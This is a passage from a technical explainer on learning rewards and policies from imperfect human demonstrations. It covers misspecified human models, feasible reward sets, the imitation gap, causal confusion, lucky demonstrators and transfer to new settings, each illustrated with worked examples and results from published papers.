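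The benefit can disappear if the model of the person is wrong. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the inferred rewards were sometimes worse than the prior, so the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may collect a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away, and a learner using the Boltzmann model would infer that the larger one isn't worth much more. A roughly correct model was often good enough. Assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength usually worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality, and so did using the wrong model of short-sightedness for a short-sighted person.

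All the people in these experiments were simulated, because the researchers would not have known real people's true reward. Chan and colleagues suggest training demonstrators to act short-sightedly on purpose, which would at least establish which bias the learner should account for.

### How wrong can the model of the person be?

An easily overlooked part of the model is the list of actions the person could have taken. If the thrower's arm can't move faster than 95 degrees per second, throws at 86 to 94 are close to the best available and suggest someone trying to reach the basket. A learner whose model allows speeds up to 200 will infer a preference for slow throws. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) analyses errors of this kind. In its example, a shopper who couldn't properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages buys the flashier one, and a robot infers that the shopper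 values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst for the true reward among the options in the robot's model, so the robot becomes more confident in the opposite reward.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses which errors the standard models can tolerate. It counts a model as robust to an error if the inferred reward still has the same optimal policies as the true one. By this standard, the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal tolerates no misspecification, Boltzmann rationality tolerates many kinds, and the maximum causal entropy model falls in between. For the thrower who hits 6 times in 10, the Boltzmann formula infers a higher reward for hits even if it gives the wrong reason for the misses, whereas the assumption of optimality fits only a reward that is equal for hits and misses.

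This tolerance doesn't extend to errors about how the person sees the future. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a wide class of models, including all three of these, can fail if they assume the wrong discount factor or the wrong probabilities for the outcomes of an action. The cause is that different rewards can produce identical behaviour. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Along a path, each state's contribution cancels against the next, so the person's behaviour doesn't change and a learner can't tell whether the extra term is there. If the learner assumes a discount factor $\gamma'$ instead of $\gamma$, the terms it can't detect have the form $\gamma'\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Under the true discount factor, these leave a remainder of

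$$(\gamma' - \gamma)\,\Phi(s').$$

Since $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny error in the discount factor can produce a reward with the wrong optimal policy. Similarly, behaviour depends only on an action's average reward, so it doesn't reveal how that reward is divided among the possible outcomes. If the learner has the wrong outcome probabilities, a division that leaves the average unchanged under those probabilities can still change the true average.

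Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, derive exact conditions for keeping the error in the reward below a chosen threshold. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although their first theorem looks just as bad. They measure the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's true policy, which is zero when the model predicts the person's choices perfectly and grows as its predictions get worse. They show that when actions are continuous, for any set of demonstrations there is a hypothetical person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one.

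The construction relies on a strange coincidence between the person's behavior and the recorded data. Suppose the data contain one action, a number between 0 and 1. The hypothetical person behaves as the model predicts, except that under one extreme range of rewards they are a billion times likelier to choose actions in a tiny window around that number. If the window is $10^{-12}$ wide, they choose from it only about once in a thousand times, so the model looks nearly perfect. But the recorded action falls in the window, which makes it overwhelming evidence for an extreme reward, and the learner's model doesn't account for this.

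Hong and colleagues' second theorem rules out such cases by requiring both the person and the model to respond smoothly to the reward. Write $\theta^*$ for the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ for the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ for the model's. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

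where $c$ is larger when the choice probabilities identify the reward more sharply. The condition (strong log-concavity) roughly means that if raising the value of chocolate makes someone choose vanilla less, raising it further never makes them choose vanilla more. Most natural biases seem to satisfy it, though Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where it fails.

The bound guarantees a nearly correct reward only when the model is nearly correct. If a hit is really worth 1 more than a miss, the Boltzmann model predicts 73% hits. A person who hits 70% of the time diverges from the model by only 0.002, and the inferred reward difference is 0.85, while for a person who hits 30% of the time the divergence is 0.40 and the inferred difference is −0.85.

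In grid worlds and the Lunar Lander game, Hong and colleagues found that the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the model of the demonstrator became more accurate. They tested simulated biases and then recordings of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. For the human test, they trained a behavioural clone on the recordings and mixed it with a near-optimal policy in different proportions to make models of varying accuracy. Each increase in the clone's share therefore moved the model directly towards the players' behaviour. A researcher improving a model of human behaviour can't be sure that each change will do this, and a change that corrects one bias could make the effect of another worse.

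Hong and colleagues also prove that a small error in the discount factor causes only a small error in the reward, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's result above. Part of the disagreement comes from Hong and colleagues' assumption that exactly one setting of the reward parameters fits the data best, which excludes the undetectable terms behind Skalse and Abate's result. The assumption was reasonable in their Lunar Lander test, where the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, but it does not hold for a learner that can choose any reward for every state.

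### Keeping every reward that fits

Another approach avoids modelling mistakes and only limits how costly they can be. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask for a number $\epsilon_k$ for each demonstrator $k$, which is the most that this person falls short of the best possible behaviour. They then keep every reward consistent with all of these bounds. Let $d_k$ list the (discounted) share of time that demonstrator $k$ spends on each combination of state and action. The feasible reward set contains every $r$ for which

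$$\max_{d}\ r\cdot d \;-\; r \cdot d_k \ \le\ \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Rewards must be nonnegative and sum to 1, because otherwise scaling them down would satisfy any bound. A linear program can search the set of rewards that satisfy the bounds, and each new demonstrator can shrink that set but not enlarge it.

Let $r = (r_h, r_m)$ be the rewards for a hit and a miss. The person who hits 30% of the time has $d = (0.3, 0.7)$, so their shortfall is $0.7(r_h - r_m)$ if hits are worth more and $0.3(r_m - r_h)$ if misses are. Under the true reward, $(1, 0)$, the shortfall is 0.7, so that is the tightest correct bound. Since the two rewards differ by at most 1, the shortfall can't exceed 0.7 in either case. With this bound, the demonstration therefore rules out no reward, not even the one that counts only misses.

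A second demonstrator hits 90% of the time and has an honest bound of 0.1 on their shortfall. If hits are worth more, the shortfall is $0.1(r_h - r_m)$, which is always within the bound. If misses are worth more, it is $0.9(r_m - r_h)$, which is within the bound only if $r_m - r_h \le 0.11$. Adding this demonstrator therefore excludes every reward that favours misses by more than 0.11.

The throws alone couldn't have produced this result, because the information about which outcome is good comes from the bounds. If someone overrates the first thrower and declares a bound of 0.3, the condition becomes $r_h - r_m \le 0.43$, which excludes the true reward and keeps every reward that favours misses. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a bound is a numerical normative assumption, and it has to come from outside the demonstrations.

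Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, had already shown that imperfect demonstrators can shrink the feasible set of rewards considerably, but their method also requires an optimal demonstrator. Someone who always hits, and is known to be optimal, rules out every reward that favours misses. If a second person hits 30% of the time and is known to fall at most 0.35 short of the optimum, a hit can be worth at most 0.5 more than a miss. Without the optimal demonstrator, the bounds on how far the others fall short have to establish whether a hit is better than a miss, as well as by how much.

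#### What the recovery theorems guarantee

Kim and colleagues measure success by a gap, the largest amount by which the policy that is optimal under the true reward falls short of the best policy under any reward left in the set. Both of their recovery theorems assume that the bounds are correct. The first guarantees a small gap if some demonstrator, or mixture of demonstrators, behaves almost optimally and has a small bound. For the 90% thrower, the guaranteed maximum is 0.3, and the actual gap is 0.11.

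The second theorem requires coverage, meaning that for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator would exceed their bound under that reward. Demonstrators who are each good at a different part of a task might jointly meet this condition, even if none of them is near-optimal overall.

The bounds still limit how far the set can shrink. Some reward makes the truly optimal policy the worst possible one, and mixing that reward with a constant one can reduce the policy's shortfall to exactly the smallest declared bound. No demonstrator can fall further short than the worst policy, so the mixed reward satisfies every bound and stays in the set. With hits and misses and a smallest bound of 0.1, the mixed reward is $(0.45, 0.55)$. To recover the true reward almost exactly, someone must therefore be able to declare that at least one demonstrator is nearly optimal.

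A small gap also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A robot that optimises $(0.45, 0.55)$ always misses, although the gap is only 0.1. A constant reward has a gap of zero but gives the robot nothing to learn from. To deal with such uninformative rewards, Kim and colleagues choose, from the rewards that remain, the one that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline policy known, or assumed, to be much worse.

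The two throwers hit 60% of the time on average. With a baseline that hits half the time, the rule picks $(1, 0)$ and the robot always hits. With three 30% throwers and one 90% thrower, the average falls to 45%, so the rule picks the remaining reward that most favours misses and the robot always misses. The rule requires a baseline much worse than the demonstrators, but this one hits more often than they do on average. Random throwing speeds, which hit only 3% of the time, would be a suitable baseline, but choosing one that is sure to be worse than the demonstrators again requires some knowledge of the goal.

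#### Counterexamples to the older methods

Kim and colleagues show that maximum-entropy IRL can fail where their feasible set doesn't. In their example, one demonstrator nearly always chooses the better of two actions, while many others always choose the worse one and have an accurate bound of 1. The bad demonstrators exclude nothing from the feasible set, so their number doesn't matter. Maximum-entropy IRL adds up everyone's evidence, so enough bad demonstrators will make the worse action look better, even if they are given less weight.

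Their example for ranking methods such as T-REX has three actions. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two nearly always take a mediocre one, and a fourth always takes the worst. The ranking correctly places each of the first three above the fourth but doesn't compare those three with each other. Two comparisons support the mediocre action and only one supports the best, so the learned reward goes entirely to the mediocre action. The example is a fair warning about incomplete rankings, but the feasible-set method has an advantage here because it also receives a bound of zero for the best demonstrator. If the ranking also placed that demonstrator above the two mediocre ones, the same loss function would give all the reward to the best action.

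#### The experiments

In the main experiment, simulated demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and the twentieth knew them all. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The table shows how far the optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

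| Demonstrators | Number | Feasible set | Maximum-entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Increasingly skilled | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One portal each | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The feasible-set method combined knowledge that no single demonstrator had, whereas maximum-entropy IRL hardly improved. But every bound in this experiment was 0.1, so the recovery theorems alone can't explain shortfalls as low as 0.043 and 0.002, and the rule for choosing a reward must have contributed. The measure would also give a perfect score to a constant reward, and Kim and colleagues don't report how well an agent trained on the learned rewards would cross the grid.

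They also tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that required one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. With all five, the trained model scored the correct solution above one with a single wrong tool 75% of the time, up from 64% with one demonstrator. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than chance. The researchers used a solution with "unknown" in place of every tool as the baseline for choosing the reward, which effectively built in the information that "unknown" was bad.

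The bounds in this experiment were also 0.1 for everyone. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real bounds may be unavailable, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on a validation set. That requires someone who can recognise good performance. This is easy for a person watching a robot throw at a basket, but when the goal of the task is in doubt, the validation set has the same problem as the demonstrations.

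## When should a successful demonstration not be copied?

Copying a demonstration can fail even if the learner knows that the demonstrator wanted the right thing and achieved it, because a demonstration shows what worked for one person, with that person's body and knowledge, on one occasion. Filtering or weighting demonstrations by quality doesn't prevent this, since the ones that mislead the learner may all receive the highest ratings.

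### When the learner has a different body

Copying requires a mapping between the demonstrator and the learner. Dautenhahn and Nehaniv (2002), in *The Correspondence Problem*, observe that the mapping seems obvious when the two bodies are alike, with left arm matched to left arm. A wheeled robot with one gripper has no left arm, so someone has to decide what would count as doing the same thing. Researchers call this the *correspondence problem*. The learner has to find its own actions that pass through the same subgoals as the demonstrator's, and those subgoals may be postures, actions or effects on the world.

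Different ways of matching a demonstration's effects can conflict. Suppose a person slides a cup 20 cm along a table, and it ends up beside a plate. If the robot's plate is further away, the robot can move its cup 20 cm or move it beside the plate, but not both, and it can't tell from one recording which is right. *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, by Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues, presents a system that generates robot commands from a recorded human demonstration, using different measures of how well the effects match.

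The NAO robot reproduced 34 successful human throws, but only 11 landed in the basket. The researchers had rescaled every throw to fit the robot's joint limits, and the robot could throw further than the basket, so all 34 would have passed a check of whether it could physically perform them. A better test of whether a learner can follow a demonstration is to run the mapped movement on the robot, or in a good simulator, and check the result.

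Michieletto and colleagues then used the mapped throws as training data for a version of the donut method. They generated 15 new throws from each of three starting sets, adding each throw to the data before generating the next. They also generated one throw per set by the usual method of following the average.

| Starting set | Mapped human throws | New throws that went in, out of 15 | Throw that followed the average |
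|---|---|---|---|
| All throws | 34 | 4 | Missed |
| Only those that missed | 23 | 11 | Missed |
| Only those that went in | 11 | 13 | Missed |

Keeping only the throws that worked on the robot's own body gave the best results, but even then the average of 11 successful throws hit the rim and bounced out, so the robot still needed to search. The full set did worse than the misses alone, which is harder to explain. Each set had only one run, and each throw influenced the later ones, so the difference may not mean much.

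#### Learning from human video

The gap between demonstrator and robot is wider when the demonstration is a video of a person, because the video doesn't record motor commands and shows a hand where the robot has a gripper. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, describes R3M, a system that learns visual features from human videos. Such features capture how objects move and interact, but to use them a robot still needs its own data or an interface that converts them into robot actions. Images can also leave an object's mass and friction uncertain, so a network may learn from video where a mug's handle is without learning how hard a particular gripper should squeeze it.

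*Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (2021) addresses cases where the demonstrator's states, actions and camera images may all differ from the learner's. Like GAIL, it uses a classifier, but with images only. Without some restriction, the classifier could identify the human demonstrator by skin, which the robot can't imitate to earn reward. The star that only the human player could collect poses the same problem. The mutual information constraints are meant to limit what the classifier can learn from appearance.

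Another approach is *implicit imitation*, which *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011) describes as watching a mentor to find out what is possible in the environment. The learner then works out its own behaviour instead of matching the mentor's. For example, a robot can watch someone open a drawer and learn that it opens and what is inside, even if the robot will pull the handle differently. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops the idea with neural networks, using only the states an expert passes through, and also aims to avoid reproducing the expert's mistakes. Implicit imitation requires a reward and practice, and the learner can be wrong about what is possible. A robot on wheels might see a person step over a ditch and wrongly conclude that it can cross too.

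Idrees and Choi's humanoid combined the two approaches by first copying a human motion and then switching to a task reward. For a robot that can practise safely, the best general remedy seems to be using the human movement to find a promising starting point, then judging the result by its effect.

### When the demonstrator knows something the learner doesn't

Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors. The demonstrator knows which one and always opens it immediately. The learner doesn't know, but could find out by looking through a window.

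If the prize is equally often on each side, half the demonstrations show someone opening the left door and half the right. To the learner, the situations look identical. Behavioural cloning therefore averages the demonstrator's choices over everything the learner can't see:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_s P(s \mid o)\,\pi_{\text{demo}}(a \mid s).$$

Here $o$ is what the learner observes and $s$ is the full state, including the location of the prize. The resulting policy chooses at random and wins half the time. If the prize is worth 1 and looking reduces the reward by 0.1, a learner that looked first would earn 0.9 instead of an average of 0.5. But the demonstrator never needed to look, so no demonstration includes looking, and more demonstrations would only bring the learner's choices closer to an even split.

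*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) uses a similar example with doors, and calls the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's the *imitation gap*. Such teachers are common in robotics because they are convenient. A program with a complete map can compute the shortest route to any room and demonstrate it thousands of times to a robot that has no map. Human demonstrators also create this gap. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024), a fruit-picking robot should turn borderline fruit on the branch to inspect it from all sides, but the human demonstrations never include this.

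#### Which hidden information matters

Copying can be safe even when the demonstrator has information the learner lacks. For example, a demonstrator might choose the left door because of a song in their head, and the learner loses nothing by not hearing it. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) work out when copying is safe, given a diagram of which variables influence which.

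One example is a drone that films traffic from above. It records the positions and speeds of the cars but can't see the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver uses. In a simplified version, the recorded traffic information $Z$, the tail light $L$ and the driver's action $X$ are each 0 or 1. The driver takes action 1 exactly when $Z$ and $L$ are equal, and always earns a reward of 1. Given $Z$, the light is equally likely to be on or off, so a policy cloned from the recordings acts at random and earns 0.5 on average. In this example, no policy based on $Z$ alone can do better. To do better, a car trained from this footage would need a sensor that can see tail lights.

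The general test is whether some set of the learner's inputs blocks every connection between the action and the reward that remains after all arrows leading out of the action are removed from the diagram. If a set does, the learner can match the demonstrator's reward by copying the demonstrator's action probabilities given those inputs, $\pi(x \mid z) = P(x \mid z)$. If no set does, the diagram alone can't guarantee success for any policy. For the doors, the prize's location influences both the demonstrator's choice and the reward, and nothing the learner sees blocks that connection. The song influences only the choice, so it does no harm.

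The condition always holds when the learner sees everything the demonstrator used and nothing else hidden affects the choice. This is the usual justification for behavioural cloning. Giving the learner more inputs can make things worse, however. In another version of the driving example, the drone also records whether a car on the left is braking. The left car's braking depends partly on the weather, which also affects the reward. The demonstrator's action is unrelated to the weather, but if a clone uses the left car's braking as an input, its actions become related to the weather and its results change.

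Zhang and colleagues compared learners on a modified set of highway recordings, measuring how far each learner's distribution of rewards was from the demonstrator's. The distance was 0.0018 for a learner that ignored the left car and 0.2937 for one that took it into account.

Even when the diagram doesn't guarantee that copying will work, the learner can sometimes use the data to match the demonstrator's results. If the action affects the reward only through an observed variable, and the learner can calculate how each action changes that variable, it can choose actions that reproduce the variable's distribution in the demonstrations. For example, if fast throws reach the right height 80% of the time and slow throws 30%, and the demonstrator's throws reached it 60% of the time, the learner should throw fast with probability $(0.6-0.3)/(0.8-0.3) = 0.6$. This method still aims only to equal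 the demonstrator, and it depends on someone drawing the diagram correctly, including the influence of things nobody recorded.

In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) extend the approach to cases with both information only the expert has and noise that neither the expert nor the learner sees. Their algorithm uses earlier parts of each recording to separate the expert's real response from the effect of the noise. They report that it outperforms existing causal methods on tasks that include simulated robots.

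#### Getting the learner to look

*Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls an expert "impossibly good" if its private information lets it earn more than any policy without that information could. A learner who lacks the information cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour, so the sensible target is the best policy the learner's own information allows. In the example, that policy is to look first, which earns 0.9, although the demonstrator earns 1.

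Asking the expert for more advice, as DAgger does, doesn't necessarily teach the learner to look first. If the learner stands in front of the doors and asks what to do, the expert answers "left" on one occasion and "right" on another. To answer "look first", the expert would have to take account of what the learner has seen. Walsman and colleagues derive criteria that an expert must meet for a learner to find its best policy from advice alone. For experts that don't meet them, they propose ELF Distillation (Explorer Learning from Follower), which also uses rewards from the environment. They report that it did better than several strong alternatives on simulated navigation and video-game tasks.

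*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* also uses reward where imitation fails. Its method, ADVISOR, trains an extra policy purely by imitation and checks how confidently that policy reproduces the expert's actions. In the corridor leading to the doors, the expert always walks forward, which the extra policy easily predicts, so the learner imitates. At the doors, the prediction is no better than chance, so the learner relies on reward instead and can discover that looking earns more of it. The method did better than both pure imitation and pure reinforcement learning across thirteen tasks.

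Reward may not be available during training. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* instead uses prior assumptions about what the reward is likely to be to decide when gathering information is worthwhile. A simpler remedy is to give the demonstrator no more information than the robot has. If a person operating a robot sees only what its cameras show, they will have to turn the fruit over too, and the recording will include that step. This is the best option when someone can still choose how to collect the demonstrations, but it doesn't help with demonstrations already recorded.

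In some tasks, the learner can find the missing information without deliberately looking for it. Suppose the prize stays behind the same door for 100 rounds, and opening the wrong door only wastes a round. A learner with a memory can guess once and then stay or switch, which wins 99.5 rounds on average. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) proves more generally that imitation methods that practise in the environment can match the expert's average reward over a long run, if the learner's history eventually reveals the hidden information and early mistakes are recoverable.

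Methods that learn only from the recordings struggle to do the same. The demonstrator opens the same door in all 100 rounds, so repeating the last choice predicts every choice after the first. A clone that learns this rule will also repeat a wrong guess for 100 rounds, which brings its average back to 50.

### When the demonstrator was lucky

Suppose a gamble pays 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, while a safe choice always pays 1. The gamble pays 0.6 on average, so the safe choice is better. In 100 demonstrations, half the people gamble and half play safe. About 10 of the gamblers win, and those are the 10 best results. A learner that copies only the best tenth of the demonstrations will always gamble and earn 0.6 on average, while one that copies all of them will average 0.8.

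More data doesn't correct this, because some gamblers will always get lucky and rank at the top. Even in a small collection where five people gamble and five play safe, there is a 67% chance that at least one gambler wins and supplies the best demonstration.

Luck can also hide the value of looking for information. If the two-door learner sometimes guesses and sometimes looks first, it earns 1 when a guess is right and 0.9 when it looks first. Someone who keeps only the best attempts will discard every attempt in which it looked.

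Inferring a reward doesn't necessarily help. Suppose an inverse reinforcement learning method receives only the winning gambles. If it is given the odds and assumes that the demonstrators chose sensibly, it must infer that a win is worth more than five safe payments, because otherwise gambling would not be the better choice. A robot that optimises this reward will gamble too.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, examine the problem in methods that learn to act by predicting actions from outcomes. One example is Decision Transformer, which learns which actions people typically took in a given state before achieving a given total reward. At run time, the user asks for a high total and the system takes the action it predicts for that total. In the gambling example, the system gambles if the user asks for 3.

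Asking for less isn't a reliable fix. In Paster and colleagues' own gambling task, the safe action always pays 1, while one of two gambles sometimes pays 1 but averages −2.5. Among all the recordings that earned 1, two thirds chose the safe action and one third that gamble. A system that imitates them therefore earns

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) \approx -0.17,$$

although the user asked for 1 and could have had it every time.

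They prove when such requests are reliable. With unlimited data, the system consistently achieves an outcome $z$ only if knowing $z$ gives no extra help in predicting the environment:

$$P(s_t \mid \text{history},\, z) = P(s_t \mid \text{history}).$$

A gamble may win only 20% of the time overall, but it wins 100% of the time among demonstrations that earned 3. The label of 3 therefore partly reflects luck, which the learner can't reproduce. The original maximum-entropy IRL method is biased towards risky actions for a related reason.

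The correction, called ESPER, has three steps:

1. Group the recordings so that each one's group helps to predict the actions in it but doesn't help to predict how the environment responds.
2. Calculate the average reward in each group.
3. Train the system to predict actions from these averages instead of from each recording's own total.

For the gamble that pays 3, the groups would ideally be "gambled", which averages 0.6, and "played safe", which averages 1. A user who asks for the highest available average then gets the safe choice.

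Paster and colleagues tested this on their gambling task and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent neglected the rightmost column 20% of the time, and the training data included a player who always used that column. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, making a tile worth 128 earned a reward of 1. The table shows each method's best average reward, out of a maximum of 1. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) is an established method that estimates the long-run value of each action.

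| Task | Predicting from total reward | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure of 0.80 is doubtful. Paster and colleagues write elsewhere that this system never averaged more than 0.2. An average of 0.2 fits the 60% win rate they report if the system lost the other games. In the game 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million frames made no difference to the uncorrected system, as the theory predicts.

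ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its grouping step can be sensitive to training settings. CQL's perfect score on the gambling task suggests that averaging over luck is the essential part, and other methods can do that too. But they all need enough examples of each choice to average. If there are only a dozen human demonstrations of a long task, a person who understands the task may have to judge which successes were flukes.

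### When the learner copies the wrong cause

A learner can also have all the information it needs and respond to the wrong part of it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light and the brake almost always go together, so a clone can predict braking from the light. On the road, it waits for the light before braking, but the light comes on only when it brakes. A clone trained with the dashboard covered has to watch for pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

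A rough calculation shows why ordinary testing misses this. Suppose a driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames in every 400. The rule "do whatever you did in the last frame" is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, which is 2 frames in 400. It predicts the recordings with 99.5% accuracy, but a car that follows it will never brake if it isn't braking at the start. A model that reacts to pedestrians and gets 98% of frames right would score worse.

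De Haan and colleagues cite driving results from Wang and others that show this pattern. Two models with the same design learned to drive in a realistic video game, but only one had access to the car's past positions. Lower values are better in every column except distance.

| Model | Perplexity on unseen recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
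| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The model with history predicted the demonstrators better but drove only about half as far as the model without it. The difference in distance is more convincing than the difference in collisions, which varied a lot (6.49 ± 5.72 with history, 3.38 ± 2.55 without). History can't always be withheld, because the learner that kept guessing between two doors needed it to find the right one. Yet the clone that repeated its first guess had the same fault as the driving model with history.

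Causal confusion is one way the compounding error described earlier starts. The light is an accurate cue in the recordings, where the driver's decisions control it, but it becomes useless once the clone is driving, because the clone's own decisions then control it.

To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs hidden. They then run it with different subsets and keep the one that earns the most reward, or ask an expert about the states where the subsets disagree most. Thirty inputs have about a billion subsets, so instead of trying them all, the method assumes that each input contributes separately to the result and estimates those contributions from a limited number of trials. On two simulated control tasks, it found the correct inputs within tens of trials. Asking an expert took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed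 hundreds on one task and tens of thousands on the other. However, asking an expert didn't work on the Atari games.

The experiments covered only fairly simple settings with a deliberately added misleading cue. The method also requires inputs that separate the cue from the real causes, and raw camera images don't do this.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the most common misleading cue, the learner's own previous action. Because this cue is known in advance, the correction is simpler, and the learner never has to practise in the environment. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) need neither a reward nor further questions to the expert, as long as someone can vary the starting state. For the car, a developer could start some recordings with the dashboard light on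 and others with it off, regardless of the brake. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that the expert really uses, but they demonstrate it only on two small control problems. Whichever correction a developer chooses, the only convincing check is to let the clone drive, because a clone that scores better on recordings can drive worse.

### When the setting changes

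Abbeel and Ng note that blindly following an expert's path wouldn't work on a highway, because the traffic is different each time. They argue for inferring a reward instead, based on reinforcement learning's founding assumption that the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

A successful demonstration should not be copied when the task or the robot differs in a way that makes the same actions fail. Suppose a demonstrator always throws the catapult's arm at 100 degrees per second and hits the basket, but the basket is then moved back, so a hit needs 110. A cloned policy whose only input is the arm's angle keeps throwing at 100 and misses. A robot rewarded for getting the ball close to the basket can practise until it finds 110. The same reward would also work for a robot with a shorter arm, which needs different speeds from the demonstrator's.

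But the learner must infer that reward from the demonstrations. If the basket stays in one place, a reward for throwing at speed 100 explains them just as well, and a robot that optimises it misses the new basket just as the clone does. This is the brake-light problem again, but in the reward instead of the policy. Demonstrations with the basket at several distances would rule out a reward for a fixed speed, although a clone that could see the basket might also learn from them to throw harder when the basket is further away.

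Inferring a reward transfers better than copying under three conditions. The reward must depend on effects that still matter in the new setting, such as where the ball lands. The demonstrations, or a designer who chooses the features, must distinguish those effects from whatever else happened to stay constant. And the robot needs a way to work out new behaviour, through practice or an accurate simulator, because a correct reward doesn't specify the movement that earns it. If the new setting is much like the old one and practice is expensive or dangerous, a good copy may be better.
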